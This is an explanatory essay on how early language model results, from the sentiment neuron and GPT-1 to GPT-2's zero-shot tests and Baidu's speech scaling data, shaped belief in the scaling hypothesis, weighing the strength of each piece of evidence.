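# How early language model results shaped belief in the scaling hypothesis

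## What the scaling hypothesis claims and what could test it

The scaling hypothesis holds that enlarging simple neural networks, along with the data and computation used to train them, is enough, or nearly enough, to produce artificial intelligence with general abilities. A neural network is a program made of many small connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. "Simple" means that the designers build in little knowledge of language, logic or the world and leave the network to learn these from data. Few researchers held the hypothesis in the mid-2010s. By the early 2020s it was guiding large investments, and much of the evidence for it came from language models.

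### Language models and the terms that describe them

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Lecture slides by the AI researcher Jason Wei use the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" and a vocabulary that includes "a", "aardvark" and "drink". The model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the next word in the real text is "drink", the training procedure calculates how each adjustable number in the network affected the probability of "drink", and changes each number slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this process for billions of tokens. Ordinary web pages can serve as training material without anyone labelling them, because the correct answers are already in the text.

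A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. The network has to run on every token, so compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute.

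Loss is the average error of the model's predictions, and lower is better. For each token one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. If the model gave "drink" a probability of one quarter, that token adds 2 bits to the sum. A probability of one half would add 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would add nothing. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to parameters, data or compute.

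Wei argues that next-word prediction, though a narrow exercise, can produce something useful because it amounts to learning a huge number of tasks at once. A model needs a fact to continue "The capital of Peru is" and a sum to continue "seven plus five makes".

This first, general training on a large body of text is called pretraining. In the late 2010s the normal next step was fine-tuning, or training the model further on labelled examples of one task. According to Brown and colleagues, this usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, with a new set for every task. Prompting requires no further training. The user supplies a text, called a prompt, and the model continues it without any change to its parameters. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces a short prompt from the GPT-3 work, which consists of the instruction "Translate English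 to French:" and, on the next line, "cheese =>". A model that continues with "fromage" has translated the word just by predicting what comes next.

That prompt is zero-shot because it contains an instruction but no examples. Adding one solved pair, such as "bread => pain", makes it one-shot, and adding several makes it few-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. They meant these terms to leave open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in pretraining. Older papers sometimes used "zero-shot" more loosely, to mean only that nobody had changed the model's parameters for the task, even if the prompt contained examples.

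### Three claims inside "scaling works"

People who say that scaling works may mean one of three things. The first is that loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. The second is that lower loss brings new abilities across many tasks. The third is that continued scaling leads to general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human intellectual abilities. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in strength.

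The claim about loss is the best established. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that loss plotted against scale on two logarithmic axes follows a straight line, with tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. This means that each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by about the same percentage. The paper compares model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the result. Finding this pattern takes careful work. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size of small model, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

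The link from loss to abilities is looser. Ganguli and colleagues found that lower loss goes with better performance on average, but a particular ability can appear abruptly. One of their examples is DeepMind's model Gopher on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, where guessing would score 25%. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average of a season.

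Any one task makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model's performance on it can change a great deal while its average loss barely changes. For example, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse with scale, was noisy, or showed no trend. Because sudden jumps count as irregular, the 39% measures how often improvement was predictable, not how often models improved. It also comes from a single set of experiments. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on a more encouraging finding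 from other research, that models with equal loss, trained on the same data, tend to have equal abilities, even ones nobody could have named beforehand. Loss therefore seems to be a fair guide to which of two models is more able, but a poor guide to when a given ability will appear.

Neither finding shows that scaling would lead to general intelligence. A table that counts which words follow which also predicts better with more text, at least up to a point, but hardly anyone would expect it to become a thinking machine. A loss curve measures errors in predicting text. It doesn't show at what loss a model could run a research project, or whether any amount of text would be enough. Branwen argued for the scaling hypothesis, but wrote "I don't know" in the essay about what abilities a further cut in loss of about 30% would bring.

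Scaling has kept producing gains, but researchers still disagree about whether it is enough to reach human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. It also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who denies that scaling language models alone will reach human-level AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

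### Strong and weak versions, and their rivals

Branwen distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. Under the strong form, researchers need a scalable architecture, a network design they can apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of data. They can then simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. Under the weak form, researchers must still find the right algorithms, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, and each module then improves with size. Branwen attributed the weak form to DeepMind, but this was an outsider's reading, and DeepMind had not published the position under that name.

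Karen Hao (2020) described a similar divide in a magazine profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*. One theory was that all the necessary techniques already exist and the remaining work is to scale and assemble them, while another was that the field needs an entirely new paradigm. Hao wrote that most researchers stood somewhere between the two. The second theory is more pessimistic than Branwen's weak hypothesis, since it holds that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) will not be enough.

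Sceptics of the period had several distinct expectations:

- Returns would diminish. Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, trained 125 networks and found that those with more than 400 units per layer were no better at making verbs agree with their subjects.
- Systems would need built-in linguistic structure or reasoning modules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, wrote that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's language model of 2019.
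- Text without contact with the world could not yield understanding. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, summed this up as "You can't learn language from the radio", and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn its meaning.

### Decisive tests and weaker evidence

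A test is decisive if one view predicts the result in advance and rival views rule it out or make it very unlikely. Most evidence is only somewhat more likely if a view is true than if it is false, so it shifts confidence without settling the question.

To illustrate the size of such shifts with invented numbers, suppose a researcher in 2019 gives the scaling hypothesis a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The researcher then learns of a result that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The researcher's confidence has more than doubled, but they still consider the hypothesis more likely false than true. A nearly decisive result, one a hundred times as likely if the hypothesis is true, would have raised the odds to 25 to 1, or about 96%.

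Statisticians call the multiplier a Bayes factor. Van Schijndel and colleagues used it to test whether larger networks were more accurate, and treated anything above 10 as strong evidence that they were. Going from 100 to 200 units per layer gave a factor of 768.5, but going from 400 to 800 gave 0.2. Against a threshold of 10, a factor of three is modest. Three such results in a row would take the invented researcher from 20% to about 87%, but only if each is independent. Results from successive models built by one laboratory, with similar designs and training text, are hardly independent.

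The size of the factor also depends on the rival hypothesis. A loss curve that keeps falling does little to separate the strong hypothesis from the weak one, because supporters of both expect it. It is stronger evidence against the view that the curve would flatten by a certain size. Branwen had held such a view, thinking that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. The falling curve is almost no evidence against Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. In their example, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the replies very accurately, but it still cannot help when one of the islanders needs help against a bear.

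Few-shot learning looks like a more promising test. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers had cited the poor few-shot performance of older systems as evidence that human learning often depends on quickly building models from prior knowledge, and not on pattern recognition alone. Later successes should count at least somewhat against this view for anyone who accepted that evidence. However, the argument was about how people learn, and a machine might succeed in a different way.

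A decisive test also needs a prediction on record, and neither side had made an adequate one. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and asked the critics "what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" Van Schijndel and colleagues had come closer than most to giving one. They estimated that their networks would need over 10 billion tokens to match people on each construction the networks had not yet mastered, and trillions to come close to perfection on most of them, which they thought impractical. But the estimate applied to LSTMs, an older type of network, and assumed that every doubling of the data would remove the same share of the errors. A newer design that mastered the same grammar after training on far more text would not have contradicted the estimate.

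## Belief in scale before GPT-2, 2014 to 2018

Some of the best-known proponents of scaling believed in it before there was much evidence from language models. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, was arguing for large networks and large datasets by 2014, based mainly on results in image recognition and translation. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, came to a similar view through speech recognition. But their first claims were narrower than the scaling hypothesis, and many of the supporting experiments changed several things at once.

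### Sutskever's argument from fast perception

In 2014 Sutskever gave a conference talk about a system that translated English into French using recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, 2014), one such network turned an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second turned that list into a French sentence. The design assumed very little about how sentences are built, so its success was evidence against the need for built-in linguistic structure more than evidence about the effect of size.

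Sutskever drew a bolder conclusion in his talk about the paper, claiming on one slide that "success is guaranteed" with a very big dataset and a very big neural network. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures quoted the line in 2024, when Sutskever spoke about the paper again after it had won an award. University of Toronto course slides that borrow the phrase include the condition that the dataset must be labelled, which means people have to supply the right answers for each new task. With that condition, the claim applies to building a good translator or image classifier, but not a general intelligence.

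Sutskever reasoned from the speed of human perception. In MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, 29* (2015), he pointed out that people recognise what they are looking at in a fraction of a second. Neurons work very slowly, so the brain must need only a few steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each one. A network with ten layers takes ten steps. If its units do roughly what neurons do, some setting of its connections should solve the same problem, and training on a large labelled dataset should find that setting. In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an August 2015 interview, Sutskever suggested that 10 or 15 layers could basically solve vision, and added that the argument went back to the early 1980s.

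This is an argument about what should be possible, not a measurement. It rests on the large assumption that an artificial unit is roughly equivalent to a biological neuron. It also covers only what people can do in a tenth of a second, so it doesn't indicate how many layers a network would need for slower tasks, such as proving a theorem.

Sutskever also explained why neural networks had disappointed in earlier decades. In a guest post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, he argued that computers had been slow, so networks were tiny, and tiny networks can't do anything very well. Datasets had been small as well. ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015) reproduced the key passage. By the time of the O'Reilly interview, he was saying that "everybody knows" the recipe of collecting a lot of data and training a big network. That was probably an exaggeration, but belief in size was no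 longer eccentric for tasks with plenty of labels.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Ilya Sutskever said he became convinced of the power of large networks in about 2010 or 2011, when he saw James Martens train a ten-layer network from scratch. Martens did this by inventing a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training, so the result that convinced Sutskever was primarily an advance in method.

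### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei came to AI from another field, joining Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he said his job was simply to build the best speech recognition system possible, with plenty of data and processors available. When he added layers to a recurrent network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, he saw "very consistent patterns". Amodei thinks the assignment made scaling easy to notice, whereas a young academic would have been looking for something clever and new.

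That is a recollection from about eight years later, but there is a record from the time. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of Baidu's English recordings, and measured how many words it got wrong. (The authors appear in alphabetical order, so Amodei's first place doesn't show which experiments were his.)

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Word error rate, noisy speech |
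|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law, the pattern that Ganguli and colleagues later reported for the loss of language models:

error = A × (hours)^(−α)

Deep Speech 2 reported that errors fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data, which corresponds to a power-law exponent α of about 0.22. The measured reductions were less regular. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. The same network was used throughout, so the experiment did test the effect of one kind of scale, the amount of data.

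They also tested size. Widening the layers of one type of network, from 18 million parameters in total to 100 million, reduced the error on ordinary speech from 10.59% to 7.78%. Another experiment made the network deeper and narrower while keeping it at 38 million parameters. Going from one recurrent layer to seven cut the error from 14.40% to 9.52%, a larger proportional reduction than the one from widening. This gain depended on batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. Without it, the gains stopped at five recurrent layers. The improvement from size, one of the three dials that Amodei remembers turning, therefore depended partly on the network's design.

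The 2015 paper concluded that speech recognition would keep improving with more labelled data. The team also guessed that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours, but lacked the labels to check. The paper made no prediction about intelligence in general. Amodei has said that he didn't either, and that he at first thought the pattern was peculiar to speech. A conversation with Sutskever, whom he met shortly before OpenAI started, helped change his mind. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei understood this to mean that networks improve reliably on any subject once their designers remove the obstacles.

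Amodei told Patel that between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same thing "over and over again", including in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota and in robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample, but Amodei said that the field had too little data and that the pattern held within the data available. He gave no figures for either field. A separate 2017 study by Baidu researchers led by Joel Hestness did publish curves for several kinds of task. Amodei's remarks on Dota and robotics are evidence only that he was looking for the pattern and believed he had seen it.

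### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

At some point Amodei wrote up the general idea in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026 he summarised its argument for Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, as being that clever techniques matter little and a few basic ingredients matter a great deal. The memo was not specifically about language models. Amodei showed it to only a few people and had still not made it public in 2023. No text seems to have been published since, which leaves only his two descriptions of its seven factors, and these don't quite match.

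| Factor | Amodei in 2023 | Amodei in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and compute | Parameters, scale of the model, compute | Raw compute |
| Amount of data | Listed | Listed |
| Quality of data | Listed | Listed, with a broad distribution |
| Length of training | Not mentioned | Listed |
| What training rewards | A sufficiently rich loss function | An objective that can keep scaling |
| Symmetries | Listed | Not mentioned |
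| Numerical stability | Conditioning | Normalisation and conditioning, as the last two factors |
| Forgotten | The seventh factor | None |

"Symmetries" refers to a match between the structure of a network and the structure of its data. A convolutional network, for instance, looks for the same features everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. In 2023 Amodei used this factor to explain why LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in the mid-2010s, have trouble using information from far back in a text.

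Size, compute, the amount of data and the length of training are matters of scale, and the rest are conditions that must hold for scale to work, so the memo did not claim that size is all that matters. The conditions make its claim more plausible but also harder to refute, because a failed attempt at scaling can always be blamed on bad data or the wrong objective. In 2023, for example, Amodei said he would be very surprised if scaling stopped improving models. If a much larger model turned out no better and no change of architecture helped, he would suspect that next-word prediction was the wrong training objective before giving up on scale.

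The date of the memo is also uncertain. In 2026 Amodei placed the hypothesis "all the way back in 2017" and then said that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out when he wrote the memo, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of OpenAI's internal work on GPT-1, which he also dates to 2017. In 2023 he remembered writing the memo around the time of the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, though he couldn't recall which came first. The date matters because a memo from mid-2017 would have been a forecast made before anyone outside OpenAI had seen a GPT model, while one from the summer of 2018 could have been partly a generalisation from GPT-1's results.

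### The sentiment neuron

By the spring of 2017 OpenAI had one striking result from a language model. Researchers had long hoped that networks could learn useful features of text without labels, but networks trained on labelled examples usually did better. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that earlier models had too little capacity and had been trained on the wrong text. One well-known system, for example, was trained on novels and then tested on reviews of consumer goods. The three researchers therefore trained a large network on text similar to the text it would be tested on.

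"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (2017) describes a recurrent network with a single layer of 4,096 units. It was trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters in total. One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. The reviews had no labels showing which were favourable.

The researchers used labels only after the network was trained. They ran labelled sentences through it, recorded the final values of its 4,096 units, and fitted a weighted sum of those values to separate positive sentences from negative ones. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, this method was right 91.8% of the time. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reported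 that the new method needed 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. With 232 of them, it equalled the earlier record, which had taken 6,920.

The fitting procedure included a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and the team noticed that surprisingly few units kept any weight. One of these units, which gave the work its name, tracked sentiment almost by itself. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at its positive value, and complaints with an occasional kind sentence when they fixed it at its negative value.

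In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the team was "very surprised" that a network trained to predict characters had learned the concept of sentiment. It suggested that this might be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step, and that training such networks on large amounts of data "may be a good approach". This resembles a cautious version of the later case for scaling language models. In the paper, Radford and colleagues were more guarded about why it worked. Tracking a review's sentiment helps a network predict its wording, but they left open why the information ended up so neatly in one unit.

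Radford and colleagues also reported a setback, under the heading "Capacity Ceiling". On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. With the full dataset the method reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier that counted short phrases. They blamed several things, including the training text, since Amazon reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere. They proposed a better architecture, a larger network and a wider mix of training text.

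The experiment is a poor test of scale. It reports results for only one large model, and the researchers used smaller candidates only to choose its settings. They also enlarged the network and matched the training text to the task at the same time, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. If anything, they put more emphasis on the text, calling it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

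### What "AI and Compute" measured

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and compute*, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) credits to Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez. The analysis estimated how many operations went into training well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or about tenfold a year. If they had doubled every two years, the rate of Moore's law, they would have grown sevenfold.

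Amodei and Hernandez measured training compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 10²⁰ operations. They estimated it either by counting the operations in a network or by multiplying the number of processors, their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend this steep.

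OpenAI was cautious about what the trend implied. In the post, it named algorithms and data alongside compute as drivers of progress, and said it focused on compute because that was the easiest to measure. It claimed that within many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but conceded that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of existing algorithms. An appendix listed important results that had used very little compute, including the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, but wrote that past trends couldn't show how long it would last or what would happen in the meantime.

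The graph plots compute over time but does not show performance, so none of this tested the scaling hypothesis. It shows that laboratories were willing to spend more, which one would expect whether scaling worked or they merely believed it did. Readers disagreed about the implications. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* noted that the figures described only the best-funded projects and might imply little about future progress if a typical researcher's resources matter more. The essay *On AI and Compute* rejected another reader's view that the analysis should make people more pessimistic about the arrival of human-level AI. Either reading is possible, since a 300,000-fold increase in compute can be seen as a powerful driver of progress or as a very large amount to need for the progress made. The pace did not last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, later estimated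 growth of four to five times a year, with signs of a slowdown at the frontier around 2018.

### GPT-1 and its overlooked plot

A month after that analysis, OpenAI released GPT-1, a modest project by the standards of the compute graph. It took 0.96 petaflop/s-days, about ten times as much as Sutskever's translation system of 2014, but roughly an eightieth of OpenAI's estimate for Google's neural translation system. Its novelty was mostly in the combination of methods. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which can draw directly on any earlier token in its window of up to 512 tokens. They also replaced the product reviews with BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance.

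Pretraining took 100 passes through these books, and fine-tuning usually took three passes over a task's labelled examples. To keep changes to the network small, the researchers rewrote each task as a single sequence of text. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and the question to each possible answer, and a small added layer scored each combination.

GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks. It raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. It fell short on some others, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it scored 91.3%, compared with 91.8% for the sentiment neuron's network and 93.2% for a later network of that type. Those networks had been trained on millions of reviews, which evidently still helped a lot on this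 task.

Radford and colleagues ran controlled comparisons to test how pretraining and architecture affected GPT-1's performance. Without pretraining, its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. With an LSTM in place of the transformer, it fell to 69.1, but the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so the drop can't be attributed to the type of architecture alone. They showed that pretraining helped a great deal, but because they tried only one size of GPT-1, they could not show that a larger model would have gained more from it.

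One plot in the paper is more relevant to scale than the records, though it attracted less notice. Radford and colleagues suspected that pretraining helps because learning to predict text better leads a model to learn many tasks. They tested this by measuring the model's zero-shot performance at points during pretraining. For sentiment, they added "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". For multiple-choice questions, they took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability after the passage and question. For ambiguous pronouns, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate noun and compared the probabilities of the rest of the sentence.

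Performance on these tests rose steadily during pretraining but was often low in absolute terms. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the model still did worse at question answering than a simple baseline that slides a window over the passage and looks for matching words. The sentiment trick, however, was right about 80% of the time without any labels. The model had learned a good deal about the tone of reviews from novels, although a year earlier the sentiment neuron paper had called it unrealistic to expect such a model to capture their exact sentiment.

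In the plot, the network and the books it trained on stay the same, and only the length of training varies. The plot therefore tests one part of scale, and it supports the claim that lower loss brings new abilities. But it covers only a few tasks, and the researchers designed tricks for each one. It also shows a single model improving as it trains, which is weaker evidence than large models beating small ones. Architecture had an effect too, since the LSTM's scores fluctuated more.

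In a Wired article by Steven Levy, which Longreads excerpted in 2023, Radford recalled being pleasantly surprised by the model again and again. He would tell colleagues that it surely couldn't do some further thing, write a quick test, and find that it "could kind of do" it. If his memory is accurate, he had not predicted these abilities. Amodei counts GPT-1 among the results that strengthened his belief in scaling, but he said in 2026 that its training text was too narrow for the model to generalise well. If he is right, the next model needed more varied text, as well as more of it.

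OpenAI's 2018 announcement of GPT argued mainly for scaling up. The company had used one machine with eight processors and about five gigabytes of text, and had seen that better language models did better on other tasks. It wrote that this left significant room for improvement through "the well-validated approach of more compute and data". The approach had good support in speech recognition, where Baidu had varied data and model size separately, but nobody had yet published that experiment for GPT models.

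## GPT-2 and tasks done from a prompt alone, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, in which Radford, Wu and colleagues varied the size of a language model but not its training data. They trained four models on the same collection of web pages, then tested them on tasks they had not been trained to do. The largest, GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. It attempted each task from a prompt alone, without the fine-tuning that GPT-1 had relied on for its records.

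### Tasks demonstrated in ordinary text

Radford and colleagues criticized the systems of the day as "narrow experts". Researchers trained each system to imitate correct examples of one task, and it often failed on slightly different material. Training one system on many tasks looked like a remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and training objective. A general system might need hundreds or thousands of pairs, which would be very hard to build by hand.

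A system for a single task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system for many tasks also needs to know which one it is doing, because the same English sentence could call for a translation or a summary. It has to estimate

p(output | input, task)

Designers had often built the task into the network, for example with a separate component for each one. But words can specify a task too. A translation example then becomes a single sequence, made up of the instruction "translate to french", the English text and the French text. A language model learns to predict every part of such a sequence, and the rules of probability split that job in two:

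log p(task, input, output) = log p(task, input) + log p(output | input, task)

A translation system trains on the last term, so a model that predicted whole sequences as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. No real model predicts that well. In preliminary experiments with sequences in this format, Radford and colleagues found that large enough language models did learn several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervised training.

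The conjecture behind GPT-2 was that web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, even though few are laid out that way, because people translate and answer questions while writing about other things. The paper prints examples from the training text. In one, somebody who hates the word "perfume" prefers the French "parfum". In another, a news report quotes a Canadian election candidate's French post and then gives the English. To predict the words after "which translates as", a model has to produce something like a translation. The researchers' "speculation" was that a model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

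Capacity probably matters because demonstrations of tasks are rare in the training text. A small model can lower its loss more by learning grammar and common facts, and only a model with spare capacity would gain much from an occasional French phrase. If so, a larger model should learn more tasks from the same text, and GPT-2's four sizes gave a rough test of this.

### WebText and the four models

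If demonstrations are scattered across the web, the training text should be as large and varied as possible. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was far larger than existing training sets, but much of it was unintelligible. Other researchers had dealt with this by selecting the pages most similar to their test. Radford and colleagues didn't want to assume in advance which tasks the model would face, so they relied on Reddit users to select pages. They collected the pages behind 45 million links with at least three points on the site. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. This collection, WebText, included no links from after December 2017, and it excluded Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

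The models largely followed the design of GPT-1. The context window grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens, and a new vocabulary built from bytes let the models assign a probability to any text, which made it easier to test them on other people's datasets. The four models had 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers and, according to the paper, 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest matched GPT-1 in size. The paper's parameter counts are slightly too low. In August 2019 OpenAI listed the models at 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million, and the notes to its published code attribute the difference to an error.

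### Predicting other people's text

The first tests measured how well GPT-2 predicted text from eight datasets built by other researchers. It set a record on seven of them without training on any, often beating models trained on text from the same dataset.

Most of the scores are perplexities. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

perplexity = 2^loss

where the loss is in bits per word. A model that always spread its bets evenly over 50 words would have a perplexity of 50, so one can read the figure as the number of equally likely words among which the model is in effect choosing.

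The largest drop in perplexity came on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 lowered the record from 99.8 to 8.6, or from about 6.6 bits to 3.1. It predicted the right word 52.66% of the time. Most of its wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it, so the researchers filtered out very common words, which raised accuracy to 63.24%. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives the earlier record as 59.23% and human accuracy as above 95%.

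GPT-2 missed the record on only one of the eight datasets, the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity of 42.2 was almost twice the previous best of 21.8. This dataset's sentences are in shuffled order, so a long context window does not help. The dataset is also the largest of the eight, so models trained specifically on it had the most data to learn from.

The table below gives some scores by model size. In the Children's Book Test, the model picks a missing word from ten candidates. WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles. The last column gives the number of datasets on which each model beat the earlier record, using perplexity as the measure for LAMBADA.

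| Parameters (as published) | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | WikiText-103 perplexity | Records out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.13 | 45.99% | 87.65% | 37.50 | 3 |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 55.48% | 92.35% | 26.37 | 4 |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 60.12% | 93.45% | 22.05 | 6 |
| 1,542 million | 8.63 | 63.24% | 93.30% | 17.48 | 7 |
| Earlier record | 99.8 | 59.23% | 85.7% | 18.3 | |

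The smallest GPT-2 model, no larger than GPT-1, already beat three of the records. On LAMBADA it improved on the earlier best by about 1.5 bits, and the thirteenfold increase in size added another 2.0. A good part of the gain over earlier work therefore came from something other than extra size, perhaps the new training text, the transformer or a weak earlier record.

### Tasks set by a prompt

The results on recognisable tasks were more mixed. The task in a Winograd problem is to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Radford and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to the two readings, much as in the pronoun test for GPT-1. GPT-2 was right 70.7% of the time. The earlier best was 63.7%, people score more than 92%, and guessing would give 50%. The test has only 273 problems, so GPT-2 solved about 19 more than the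 earlier best, and chance alone could move such a score by about five percentage points either way.

CoQA tests reading comprehension through conversations about a passage, in which a question may be as short as "Why?" GPT-2's prompt was the passage, the conversation so far and "A:". It scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answers. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. People score about 89, and a system based on Google's language model BERT was already close to that. The researchers inspected GPT-2's answers and found that it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

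GPT-2 answered factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset without a passage to consult, so its answers had to come from its parameters. It got 4.1% exactly right. A baseline that gives one stock answer for each question type, such as "who" or "where", gets 1.0%, and the smallest of the four models did no better. Systems that look up documents got 30% to 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right. The probabilities that GPT-2 gave its answers were quite informative, though. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. It gave a probability of 83% to its correct answer that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and 59% to its wrong answer that California is the largest American state by area.

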